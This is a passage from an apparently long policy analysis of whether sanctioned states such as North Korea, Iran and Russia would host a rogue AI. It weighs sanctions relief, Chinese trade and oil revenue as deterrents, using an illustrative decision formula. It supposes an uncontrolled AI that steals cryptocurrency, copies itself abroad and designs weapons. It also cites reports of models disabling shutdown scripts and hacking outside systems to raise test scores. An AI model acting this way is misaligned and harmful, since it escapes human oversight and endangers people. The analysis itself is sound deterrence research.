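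The licence lasted about two weeks. The United States revoked it on 7 July after attacks on three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz (Gulf Times, *US revokes Iran oil waiver*, 2026). By late November, President Trump was saying that Iran would not make an acceptable deal (Khalil, *US Treasury Sanctions Iranian 'Oil Trustees' Over Revenue Collection*, 2026).

How much further the sanctions on Iran can go depends mostly on third countries. The August campaign aimed secondary sanctions at Iran's technology, gold and shipping sectors (Casiano 2026, *US aims for 'economic asphyxiation' of Iranian regime*). *Trump's Iran "D-Day" leaves sanctions hammer hanging* (Basu 2026) described it at its launch as a "slow-burn" campaign, with the heaviest penalties held back. American sanctions experts thought it could be an effective escalation, but only if Washington acted on its threats (Raufoglu, *What If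 China Doesn't Play Ball?*).

Washington has since used some of that reserve. By 2 December, according to the Treasury, it had sanctioned 1,700 people, companies and ships over Iran since February 2025, including targets in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury said the campaign had halted Iran's oil trade and cut the government off from the networks it uses to move money. The Treasury has an interest in calling its campaign a success, but Shalal also reports that food prices are rising sharply and the currency has hit a record low.

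An official told reporters that "any lifeline that Iran has is going to be targeted", so Iran still has something to lose. But if the United States means to cut every lifeline anyway because of the nuclear programme, Iran loses nothing more by hosting a rogue AI. Washington can deter hosting only with measures it would not otherwise use, or by offering to lift some of those in force, and the blockade gives it a great deal to offer.

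### Russia

The sanctions on Russia have the most obvious gaps on paper, since none come from the UN. The EU's list has grown steadily since 2014, but in November 2026, nearly five years into the full-scale war, the EU still found almost 50 Russian banks and financial institutions to add. The Council of the EU's *EU lists 113 individuals and entities* (2026) announced them among 113 new names. According to Xinhua's *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list* (2026), the others included companies that manage refineries and the St Petersburg oil terminal, and the sole shareholder of Wildberries, a large online shop.

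Nine days later the EU restricted trade with another 15 companies and organisations linked to the arms industry, according to the Council of the EU's *EU restricts trade with 15 entities linked to Russia’s military* (2026). Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions* (2026) reports that the European Commission had already proposed a further package covering banks, cryptocurrency, refineries, soldiers and athletes.

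Larger exemptions remain. Western governments have generally left trade in food and medicine open. Several EU countries run Soviet-designed nuclear reactors, and the EU has been slow to restrict the Russian fuel they use. A 2024 American law bans imports of Russian enriched uranium but allows waivers until the end of 2027. Closing these gaps would cost Russia substantial revenue, though some are due to close anyway. In October 2025, for example, the EU decided to end imports of Russian liquefied natural gas by January 2027, so Russia is set to lose that market whether or not it hosts an AI.

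The same is true of the November listings, which the EU imposed because of the war in Ukraine. If Russia already expects a new package every few months for as long as it fights, a threat to blacklist another 50 companies over a rogue AI adds little.

Threatening Russia's foreign banking partners could do more. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry, and banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began delaying or refusing Russian payments. Their response fits Drezner's finding that economic threats often work before anyone carries them out. Washington had to punish very few of the banks, so most of the penalties are still available.

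### Russia's frozen reserves

The most valuable thing Western governments could still take from Russia is money they have already frozen. They blocked roughly $300 billion in Russian central bank reserves in 2022. About €210 billion of that is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

Russia can't use the frozen money but still legally owns it. As the bonds matured they turned into cash, on which Euroclear earns interest. Since 2024 the EU has taken most of the resulting profit for Ukraine, and the G7 countries arranged a $50 billion loan to Ukraine to be repaid from those profits. Russia has therefore lost this income for now.

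For years the freeze on Russia's reserves depended on a unanimous vote of EU governments every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU replaced the vote with an open-ended ban on returning the money. That month its leaders discussed using the reserves to fund a loan to Ukraine. Belgium feared that it would have to repay Russia if a court ruled against the plan, and the leaders decided that the EU would borrow €90 billion instead. They reserved the right to use the Russian money to repay the loan.

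International law generally protects a central bank's property from seizure by foreign states, which makes confiscation legally difficult. Supporters reply that a state may respond to another state's serious breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful. But countermeasures are meant to make the offender comply, so they should be reversible as far as possible, and confiscation is hard to reverse. Some European officials also worry that confiscation would lead other governments to move their reserves out of euros.

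A European threat to confiscate the reserves over a rogue AI might not be credible. The invasion of Ukraine had not overcome the objections to confiscation by the end of 2025, and sheltering an AI might look less serious than the invasion until the AI had done great harm. Europe could also carry out the threat only once. After that, Russia would no longer have the return of the money as a reason to comply.

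Russia still acts as though it could recover its frozen reserves. In December 2025 its central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court for about 18 trillion roubles, or roughly $230 billion. American and Russian envoys had worked on a 28-point peace plan, which leaked in November 2025. It would have put $100 billion of the reserves into American-led reconstruction in Ukraine, with half the profits going to the United States, and much of the rest into a joint American and Russian investment fund. The plan also proposed lifting sanctions in stages and inviting Russia back into the G8, the group of large economies that suspended it in 2014.

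European governments, which control most of the money, objected to much of this plan. A year later they were still adding sanctions, partly in response to Russian demands (Euronews, *EU readies fresh sanctions on Russia to counter 'absurd' demands*, 2026). Still, Russia has seen in writing what it might get from a settlement, and it could lose that by hosting a rogue AI.

### What hope of relief is worth

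A government that hosts a rogue AI loses relief only to the extent that it expected to get some. The loss can be written as

L = (p₀ − p₁) × V

V is the value of the relief, p₀ is the chance of getting it without hosting, and p₁ is the chance of getting it after other governments discover the AI. L is one of the costs of discovery in the decision rule, so the state multiplies it by q, the chance of discovery.

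In the invented example, the state that already thought an attack likely gained 10 from hosting, expected costs of 6.5, and had an even chance of discovery. Suppose sanctions relief is worth 30 to it. If discovery would cut the chance of relief from 40 per cent to 10, L is 9. The even chance of discovery adds half of this to the expected cost, making it 11, and the state refuses. If the chance of relief is only 5 per cent without discovery, L can't exceed 1.5. The expected cost is then at most 7.25, and the state hosts. With these numbers, hope of relief changes the decision only if discovery would reduce the chance of relief by more than about 23 percentage points.

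The three governments have good reasons to think p₀ is low. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and restored its sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The oil licence of 2026 lasted a quarter of its promised 60 days. If a government expects relief to last only a quarter as long as promised, V falls from 30 to about 7.5. Even with a drop from 40 per cent to 10, it would then lose only 2.25, and the state in the example would host.

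American presidents can't always ease sanctions when they want to. A 2017 law lets Congress review, and try to block, major sanctions relief for Russia, and a 2016 law ties relief for North Korea to progress on issues including its prison camps and the foreigners it has abducted. Sanctions can also remain after their original purpose is gone. In 1974 Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union because the Soviet government prevented Jews from emigrating. Congress kept the law in force against Russia until 2012, more than 20 years after the emigration restrictions had ended.

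The UN veto makes sanctions hard to lift as well as hard to impose. Russia and China can't end the sanctions on North Korea if the United States, Britain or France objects. At the Hanoi summit in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle North Korea's main nuclear complex if Trump supported lifting most of the UN sanctions adopted in 2016 and 2017. Trump refused, and North Korea has since declared its status as a nuclear power irreversible. If sanctions relief depends on disarmament, North Korea has little hope of relief to lose by hosting a rogue AI.

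Other governments could partly avoid this problem by keeping the penalty for hosting separate from every older dispute. They might, for instance, cut off a named group of foreign banks and promise to reconnect them once the host had shut down particular machines. That promise would be easier to believe than an offer of general relief, because keeping it wouldn't require Congress to forgive a nuclear programme or Ukraine's allies to accept a peace settlement. The host would still have to trust those governments not to find another reason to keep the banks cut off.

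Hosting could even raise the chance of relief, which would make L negative. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. A ruler who remembered this might take in a rogue AI partly to trade its shutdown for sanctions relief later. That deal would be harder to verify, because a host could hide a copy of the AI's weights on a few disks, while inspectors could seal and monitor a reactor. Other governments would have to grant relief without being sure that every copy had been shut down.

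## What China could withhold

A state that hosts a rogue AI could lose trade as well as face new sanctions, and China is the trading partner whose reaction would matter most. It sells North Korea almost all of its imports, and it sells Russia and Iran goods that Western countries will no longer sell them. In the decision rule, T is the trade a host expects to lose if other governments discover the AI. For these three states, T depends mainly on how much China would be willing to stop selling.

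### Food and fuel for North Korea

China accounted for 98.2 per cent of North Korea's trade in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026). North Korea imported $2.66 billion of goods that year and recorded $469 million of exports, enough to pay for less than a fifth of its imports. Trade has kept growing since. Chinese customs recorded $2.53 billion of trade with North Korea in the first ten months of 2026, including nearly $2 billion of Chinese exports, according to AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). At that rate the year's total will pass the $2.79 billion of 2019, the last year before the pandemic, though trade was much larger before the 2017 sanctions.

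In those ten months China sent 47,900 tonnes of wheat flour, 40 per cent more than a year earlier but less than two kilograms per person. Soybean oil was North Korea's second-largest import from China in October, at $12.8 million, as Sokolin (2026) reports in *Fabrics and human wigs drive North Korea-China trade in October*. North Korea grows most of its own grain, so it could survive without Chinese flour, but its farms need fertiliser and diesel.

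Most of North Korea's crude oil comes from China through a pipeline under the Yalu River. China stopped publishing the amounts in 2014, but outside estimates are around half a million tonnes a year, close to the UN limit of four million barrels. Russia sends refined fuel and medicines, but Joung Eun-lee, a researcher at a state institute in Seoul, told Reuters that only China makes a wide enough range of goods to supply nearly everything else. Satellite images from November show dozens of lorries at a new bridge to China and a handful of vehicles at a new one to Russia.

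### Machine tools and electronics for Russia

Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data after it invaded Ukraine, so Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, reconstructed its trade from other countries' records. They found that 58 per cent of Russia's imports in the first four months of 2026 came from China. Over the twelve months to April, China sold Russia $111 billion of goods, about two and a half times as much as the next nine suppliers combined. Russia made up only 3.6 per cent of China's goods trade in 2025. Chinese exports to Russia rose by more than 20 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Bank of Finland bulletin *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (BOFIT, 2026).

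The hardest goods to replace are those with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, microelectronics, optics and drone parts. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that China supplies nearly 90 per cent of the critical technology Russia gets despite Western sanctions, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. *China says it didn't start the war* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an allegation that a Chinese state-owned company shipped 46 tonnes of carbon fibre, enough for 1,300 attack drones, to a sanctioned Russian factory. Beijing denies involvement in the war.

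Some of this technology is Western. *Russia's War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can't Solve*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes Chinese suppliers bringing Western machine-tool technology into Russia's arms industry. China controls the supply route for those goods but not their production.

Chinese companies can also stop supplying a sanctioned state without an order from Beijing. Their exports to Russia fell sharply in the spring of 2022 and then recovered. Deryugina and Shepotylo think companies held back to see how the West would respond, and resumed business when the penalties they feared did not come. If Washington threatened to punish anyone who supplied a state that hosted a rogue AI, the same companies might hold back again, regardless of the Chinese government's view of the AI.

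On 18 November 2026, Beijing began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors. Russia uses some of the engines in its Shahed attack drones. The rules took effect on the day Putin arrived in Shenzhen for talks with Xi Jinping and President Trump. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner welcomed the rules but said they still did not cover some critical parts. Licensing lets Beijing apply pressure quietly, because officials can delay or refuse shipments without announcing a new policy.

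### Industrial goods and weapons for Iran

Before the war, China sold Iran roughly $9 billion of goods a year, mostly machinery, vehicles, parts and electronics. The American blockade has kept the main sea route closed since April, so China can now withhold only the goods that still get through, such as those that can travel by rail through Central Asia.

China's military supplies may matter more to a government at war. In a report on China's role in the conflict, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, lists 64 examples of Chinese support for Iran. *日媒：美國會指控中國「多方面」支援伊朗 包括400枚便攜式防空飛彈擊落美軍機* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, summarises several. In March an Iranian cargo ship left the Chinese port of Zhuhai with chemicals for making missile fuel. In May Hong Kong companies secretly sold Iran about 400 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Iran's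 armed forces also used BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, to track American and Israeli forces.

China says it gives Iran no direct military support, and the evidence that it does comes mainly from the United States. American officials also said that Chinese entities gave Iran satellite images of a base in Jordan before an attack there killed three American soldiers. The officials did not name the entities or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement, as Feng (2026) points out in *US attempts to blame China for Jordan base attack*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If the commission is right about the missiles, Iran could lose a source of air defence by hosting an AI that Beijing wanted shut down.

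### Votes and diplomatic cover

China's veto in the UN Security Council is worth less to these states than it seems, because Russia has one too. If China stopped protecting North Korea or Iran, Russia could still block a resolution. In 2024, Russia's veto was enough to end the UN panel that monitored North Korean sanctions, even though China abstained.

China's support outside the Council may be harder to replace. A 1961 treaty commits China and North Korea to help each other if either is attacked, and Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026) notes that both governments marked its 65th anniversary this year. Beijing could say that the treaty did not cover a strike on a data centre running a rogue AI. Global Times made a loosely similar argument in August 2017, when it said China should stay neutral if North Korea fired missiles at the United States first and the Americans retaliated. North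 Korea has since signed a defence treaty with Russia, so it would still have an ally.

### Chips and connections

Neither North Korea nor Iran makes advanced processors, and Russia's factories are roughly two decades behind the leading ones. American export rules bar Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, from selling to any of the three countries. A host that needed more compute would have to buy Chinese chips or smuggle in American ones.

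China is short of chips itself. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report on the dangers of Chinese AI, says that China also seeks out American chips it isn't supposed to have. Any chips China passed to a host would leave fewer for its own companies.

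A host could start with far fewer processors than Horinger holds. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell AI servers, worth about $300 million, in five months. Each server holds eight processors, or nearly 9,000 in all. If each copy of a large AI model needed 16 processors, these servers could run about 550 copies at once. Russia can evidently get hardware without China's help. North Korea would find that harder, since nearly all its trade crosses the Chinese border.

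If China cut off chip supplies, the host would struggle to expand its data centre or replace broken parts, but the AI could keep running for years on the chips already installed.

China could act faster against North Korea's internet access, which depends on two foreign companies, China Unicom and Russia's TransTelecom. To cut the country off completely, Russia would have to close its link as well. Without a connection, a rogue AI could not steal cryptocurrency or copy itself abroad, though it could still design weapons.

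### What the 2017 cuts achieved

China has put pressure on North Korea before. In early 2003 oil reportedly stopped flowing through the pipeline for three days. Chinese officials blamed a technical fault, but North Korea joined talks in Beijing that April, and some observers concluded that China had sent a warning.

China applied much heavier pressure in 2017. It suspended imports of North Korean coal in February, then voted for the UN resolutions that banned most of North Korea's other exports. Chinese customs recorded just over $200 million of imports from North Korea in 2018, 88 per cent less than the year before. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North Korean economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018.

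Much of the damage has lasted. North Korea's exports in 2025 were the highest in eight years but only about a quarter of the $1.77 billion it sold in 2017. Its trade with China in April 2026 was the largest for any month since December 2017, according to the South China Morning Post, but North Korea was now selling mainly tungsten ore, wigs and false eyelashes.

The cuts did not stop the weapons programme. While its trade was falling, North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in July 2017, its most powerful nuclear device in September and a longer-range missile in November. Kim paused such tests in 2018, and at Hanoi he asked for relief from most of the recent UN sanctions, so the loss of trade evidently mattered to him. But he had also just finished a successful series of tests and did not urgently need more. He kept the weapons and resumed testing long-range missiles in 2022.

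China did not cut off crude oil, its strongest measure. The UN limit on crude was close to what analysts thought China was already supplying, so the pipeline stayed open. North Korea was willing to accept a large loss of export income to keep its nuclear weapons, but the episode doesn't show how it would respond to a loss of oil.

### Russian money

North Korea now depends less on what it earns from China. It has sold Russia shells and missiles since 2023, and in late 2024 it sent soldiers. Olena Guseinova, a researcher in Seoul, estimated in 2024 that the arms were worth between $1.7 billion and $5.5 billion. South Korea's intelligence service said Russia was paying about $2,000 a month for each soldier. At that rate, 10,000 soldiers would bring in $240 million a year, roughly half of North Korea's recorded export earnings in 2025.

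Russia also compensates North Korea with goods. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated from satellite images that North Korean tankers collected more than a million barrels of oil from a Russian port between March and November 2024. The UN allows North Korea half that amount of refined petroleum a year. ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026) reports that closer ties with Russia have given Kim more leverage over China.

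Sanctions have weakened China's power as a buyer. China bought a little over $530 million of North Korean goods in the first ten months of 2026. If it stopped all purchases, North Korea would lose roughly $650 million a year in recorded exports, and Russian payments could make up for much of that.

China's power as a seller has held up better. North Korea gets money from Russia and from stealing cryptocurrency, but it still needs food and factory supplies, and it spends much of its foreign income on Chinese goods. If China refused to sell, extra money from Russia would help only to the extent that Russia or smugglers could supply the same goods. Russia's payments may also not last. Lim Soo-ho, an analyst at a think tank run by South Korea's spy agency, told the Associated Press that North Korea can't know how Russia will treat it after the war in Ukraine, and that only China can serve as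 its "safety net".

### Reasons for Beijing to punish a host

For several years, Chinese officials have described loss of control over AI as a danger. In 2025 the country's main AI standards body published a framework in which it warned of systems trying to break free of human control, according to China Daily. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw the framework as a sign of growing concern about this risk.

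The next version, National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), went further. It notes that AI has begun to speed up its own development and questions whether people will be able to foresee and control where it goes. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and others that broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

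Xi used similar language at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, urging governments to "forestall loss of control". The quotation appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants international limits on AI and so has reason to pick encouraging statements. Xi has since told Trump much the same, and the two governments have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Thorbecke (2026) describes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

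These statements show that Chinese officials recognise the danger, but not what Beijing would sacrifice to prevent it. The framework is guidance rather than binding law, as an interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) makes clear, and it was written mainly for people who develop and use AI.

China's interests give a stronger reason to expect action. A rogue AI in North Korea could attack Chinese banks and power grids as easily as American ones, and one of North Korea's two internet links runs through a Chinese company. Remler writes that the Communist Party tolerates no independent centres of power. An uncontrolled AI with its own money and a protector across the border would be such a centre. This is an inference from how the party treats people and companies, and it has not been tested with an AI.

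### Reasons to leave the host alone

China's oldest worry about North Korea is that it might collapse, which could send refugees across their border of about 1,400 kilometres and put American troops on the other side. China's restraint over oil in 2017 and its recent diplomacy both fit this concern. In December 2026 Xi promised Kim "firm support" and more trade, and The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026) notes that neither country's state media mentioned North Korea's nuclear programme. China might tolerate a rogue AI next door as it seems to tolerate nuclear weapons, although Kim controls the weapons and has reason not to use them against his main supplier, while nobody could promise that the AI would not act against China.

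Rivalry with the United States gives China another reason to do nothing. When the US Treasury secretary announced new sanctions on Iran in August, he urged China to cooperate, according to Al-Monitor's *Bessent says US will impose toughest ever sanctions on Iran* (2026). Weeks later, Fulco wrote in *Why China Is Unlikely To Pressure Iran Ahead Of Trump-Xi Summit* that Beijing seemed to be advertising its influence over Iran to gain leverage in its own talks with Washington. The two governments could end up bargaining over a rogue AI in Iran as well. The United States might also not press China hard enough, since Raufoglu's *As Trump Courts Xi, Pressure Mounts To Confront China* describes members of Congress asking Trump to be tougher on Chinese suppliers to Iran.

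China might not believe the accusation. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" designed to hold China back. It could dismiss an American intelligence report about a rogue AI in Pyongyang the same way, especially if Washington would not reveal its sources.

Beijing might also want the AI for itself. Chinese developers already train models on the outputs of better American ones, Remler says. A copy of the weights would be worth far more than those outputs. Kim could offer a copy in return for protection, and Chinese engineers might think they could run it safely. There is no direct evidence that Beijing would take such an offer. It has tried hard to get American AI, but so far only systems it could switch off.

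These reasons apply with different force to Russia. China would not expect a few refused shipments to make Russia collapse, and would worry more about weakening a partner against the United States. The USCC's *China-Russia Fact Sheet* calls China "indispensable" to Russia but also lists sources of friction between them, including North Korea.

### How large a threat a host would face

Fear that the host state would collapse is a reason for China not to cut off oil and food, but a much weaker reason not to stop chip shipments, close an internet link or refuse licences for a few machine parts. Those measures would do China little harm and would affect the AI more directly than the population. Beijing could also take them without admitting that Washington was right.

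In the decision rule's invented numbers, a state that already expects an attack gains 10 from hosting, at an expected cost of 6.5 if T is 6. It would refuse to host if T rose above 13. If losing all Chinese trade would mean a loss of 60 out of 100, T passes 13 once the state thinks there is more than about a 22 per cent chance that discovery would lead China to cut it off completely. If the state expected to lose only chips worth 10, it would host even if it were certain of losing them.

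China's threat works only if the host hears it before the AI has started running and copied itself elsewhere. After that, China can punish the host but may no longer be able to get the AI shut down. A private warning would be enough, and other governments might never learn of it. China reportedly gave Russia such a warning over nuclear weapons.

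## Oil revenue and its buyers in China and India

China matters to these states as a customer as well as a supplier. Oil is Russia's largest export, and it was Iran's until an American blockade stopped the tankers this summer. China and India buy most of Russia's exported oil, and China bought nearly all of Iran's. If hosting a rogue AI drove these buyers away, the lost revenue would add to T in the decision rule. North Korea exports no oil, so it has no such revenue to lose.

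### From the well to the budget

Sanctioned oil becomes state income in six steps, and other governments can interfere with most of them.

1. A company pumps the oil. State-owned Rosneft and privately held Lukoil produce about half of Russia's, according to BOFIT (2025). If a company can't ship or refine its oil, its storage tanks fill up and it has to shut wells, so damage to a port or pipeline can also cut production.
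2. A tanker carries it abroad. The G7 countries forbid their shipowners and insurers to handle Russian oil sold above a capped price, so sellers turn to the shadow fleet, tankers with obscured ownership, insurance or flags. Governments can blacklist these ships, seize them or block their route.
3. The seller gives a discount. Buyers want compensation for the legal risk, and long voyages on scarce ships cost more. Tighter sanctions can widen the discount even if the volume of exports stays the same.
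4. A refinery turns the crude into petrol, diesel and other fuels, whose origin is then hard to trace. Importing countries can refuse fuel from refineries that use sanctioned crude. The EU does so in law, but twelve shipments from refineries that process Russian crude still reached its ports in October 2026.
5. The buyer pays, often in Chinese yuan or Emirati dirhams and through banks that do little business in dollars. Washington can threaten those banks with secondary sanctions.
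6. The government takes its share. Russia taxes the oil companies, but it also pays refiners to keep fuel cheap at home, and those payments rise with world prices. In Iran a state company sells most of the oil, and the government gives some crude to the armed forces to sell for themselves. Outsiders can do little at this stage except push down the price on which the tax depends.

### What Russia and Iran sell

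The table compares Russia's latest figures with Iran's before and after the blockade.

| | Russia, October 2026 | Iran before the war | Iran, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports per day | 5.3 million barrels of crude, 1.5 million of refined products | About 2 million barrels of crude | Almost no crude, some refined products |
| Main buyers | China and India | China | None for new crude |
| Discount per barrel | $22 | About $10 | Very little new oil to price |
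| Oil and gas as a share of state income | About a fifth | Roughly a third | Unknown |

Russia earned $21.1 billion from oil exports in October, up from $17.5 billion in September, according to *Russia Chartbook* (2026) by the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre. The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly Western governments, gave a similar estimate of $21.2 billion, about 65 per cent more than a year earlier, as reported in gCaptain's *Russia Oil Revenues Hit Five-Month High on Crude Rally, IEA Says* (2026).

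The increase came from a higher world oil price. In November 2025 Urals, Russia's main export grade, sold for as little as $36 a barrel, with discounts to the Brent benchmark of up to $23, according to The Moscow Times (2025). By October 2026 the average discount on Russian oil was about the same, but the Urals price that Russia uses to calculate taxes had reached $101.50 a barrel, according to Kommersant's *Нефтегазовые доходы бюджета выросли в ноябре на 45% год к году* (2026).

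The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a Helsinki research group, estimated that Russia earned €754 million a day from oil, gas and coal exports in October 2026 (Wickenden, *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, 2026). China bought €10.7 billion worth that month, about 46 per cent of the total, and India bought €6.4 billion, about 27 per cent. Both amounts were records. Since December 2022, China has bought 50 per cent of Russia's crude exports and India 37 per cent, according to CREA's *July 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026).

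The Russian government receives only part of this money. Its oil and gas revenue in November was 768.6 billion roubles ($9.36 billion), about a fifth of all budget income, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026). The share was about two-fifths in 2022, when the full-scale war began, so the budget now depends less on oil and gas.

High prices have also helped the budget less than they helped exporters. Oil and gas revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 5.47 trillion roubles, 17 per cent less than a year earlier. The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to lower output, Ukrainian attacks and a stronger rouble, which means each dollar of oil brings in fewer roubles in tax. Subsidies took a further share of the revenue. KSE estimates that the government paid the industry a total of about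 580 billion roubles in October alone.

Iran's accounts are much less clear, partly because its armed forces sell some of the oil. The country exported nearly 650 million barrels of crude in the year to April 2026, according to gCaptain's *Iran’s Main Oil Terminals Remain Empty as US Blockade Bites* (2026). At an assumed $60 a barrel, that would have earned about $39 billion.

### How Indian refiners have responded to pressure

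India has twice had to choose between cheap oil and good relations with the United States. In May 2018, after Washington left the nuclear deal with Iran, India's foreign minister said her country followed UN sanctions but not those of individual states. Indian refiners were then buying around half a million barrels of Iranian crude a day, roughly a tenth of India's imports. The United States let India and seven other buyers continue for six months, and ended the exemption in May 2019. Indian refiners stopped buying almost at once. *The US Blockade of Iran Holds* (Brooks, 2026) notes that they had still not resumed significant purchases when the war began in 2026.

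Indian refiners resisted American pressure for longer over Russian oil. In August 2025 the United States put an additional 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods to make India stop buying it, which the trade site Oil & Gas Advancement describes as part of a pressure campaign. Imports did not fall. On 22 October Washington sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, and gave their customers until 21 November to end their dealings with the two companies. Reliance Industries, India's largest private refiner, and two other refiners paused their purchases, according to Outlook India's *India Maintains €2.5 Billion Russian Oil Purchases In October*.

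| Month | Situation | Russian crude for India, barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Before the tariff | 1.63 million shipped |
| October 2025 | Tariff in force, new sanctions late in the month | 1.87 million shipped |
| November 2025 | Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil take effect | 0.80 million shipped |
| July 2026 | American waiver, Gulf oil scarce | 2.8 million delivered |
| October 2026 | Gulf supplies still limited | 2.05 million delivered |
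| November 2026 | Gulf supplies recovering | 1.65 million delivered |

The shipping figures come from S&P Global, which counts cargoes as they leave Russia. The October figure, from *Russian crude exports hit record high in Oct* (Lin, 2025), includes a rush to ship oil before the deadline. *Sanctions slash Russian crude exports, products stay under pressure in November* (S&P Global, 2025) reports a fall of 57 per cent the next month, which leaves about 0.8 million barrels a day. The July 2025 figure is calculated from S&P Global (2026), which counted 994,000 barrels a day in July 2026, 39 per cent less than a year earlier.

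The delivery figures come from the data firm Kpler, via Prokerala's *India's Russian oil imports fall as refiners diversify sourcing* (2026). Timing probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between Kpler and S&P about July 2026. S&P's numbers imply that about 2.4 million barrels a day left for India in June, and a tanker from the Baltic takes about a month to get there.

The tariff and the sanctions probably had such different effects because they hit different companies. The tariff hurt Indian exporters of clothes and jewellery, who don't buy crude. The sanctions threatened refiners such as Reliance, which borrows from international banks and sells fuel to the West. Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Rosneft, instead came to depend almost entirely on Russian crude. The EU had already sanctioned it in July 2025, and other suppliers had backed away. Nayara is a small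 commercial example of the argument that heavily sanctioned states have little left to lose.

India's purchases of Russian oil more than recovered in 2026 because the United States eased its sanctions. After the war with Iran began, it gave India a waiver to buy from the sanctioned Russian companies, according to CREA's *February 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026). By mid-October President Trump had also waived several sanctions and tariffs linked to Russian oil, Rao (2026) reports in *India's imports of Russian crude dip in Sep amid price rise*. Indian refiners needed the oil because the fighting had cut deliveries from the Gulf.

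Indian buyers turned away from Russian oil again when Gulf oil came back. India's imports from Saudi Arabia and Iraq rose from 1.03 million barrels a day in October to 1.61 million in November. Saudi and Iraqi crude was selling below the Dubai benchmark while Urals still cost more than Dubai, according to *Мінус 40% від літнього рекорду* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Russian oil that is cheap at a Russian port can be expensive in India, largely because of freight. Indian buyers respond to prices, threats against their own companies and the supply of other oil, and have shown no particular loyalty to Russia.

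China's record is more mixed. Its state oil companies also paused seaborne purchases from Russia after the October 2025 sanctions, but its small independent refineries kept buying Iranian crude through years of American sanctions. These refineries have few foreign assets to protect, so, much like Nayara, they have little to fear from exclusion from the dollar.

### Tanker seizures

Governments can also reduce oil income by stopping tankers, which doesn't require persuading buyers to purchase less. In January 2026 American forces seized the Marinera, a tanker that had recently acquired a Russian flag, in the North Atlantic. Later that month the French navy boarded the Grinch in the Mediterranean after it had sailed from Murmansk. France released it after its owner paid a fine.

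Seizures on this scale cost Russia very little directly. A million barrels is a large cargo for a tanker leaving a Baltic port, but Russia exports that much crude in about four and a half hours. The greater danger for Russia is that shipowners will demand more money to take the risk, which would widen the discount on its oil.

Russia has responded by making its tankers legally harder to stop. A warship may board a ship that has no valid nationality, but a ship with a genuine flag is protected by the state whose flag it flies. According to Wickenden's figures, 112 shadow tankers were using false flags in October 2025, and 40 were a year later. Over the same period, Russian-flagged tankers in the shadow fleet increased from 20 to 62, and their share of the fleet's oil deliveries rose from 6 per cent to 47. A government that tried to seize those ships would risk a confrontation with the Russian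 navy. Pipelines, which mostly serve China, avoid the problem. They carried about €97 million of Russian crude a day in October, more than a fifth of the total.

### Ukrainian strikes on refineries and ports

Ukraine's drones have done more damage than seizures. Russia exported about a third less refined fuel in October 2026 than a year earlier. Tuapse, on the Black Sea, was Russia's fourth-largest port for oil products before 2022 but has loaded none since August. Product exports from Novorossiysk were about 80 per cent lower than in October 2025.

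When a refinery stops working, its owner can still export the crude. Over the year, Russia's exports of refined products fell by roughly 0.7 million barrels a day, while its crude exports rose by about 0.2 million, or 4 per cent. Strikes on crude terminals make this harder. After a drone hit the Caspian Pipeline Consortium's terminal near Novorossiysk on 19 July, the terminal loaded only one shipment between 22 and 26 July, though most of the crude it handles comes from Kazakhstan.

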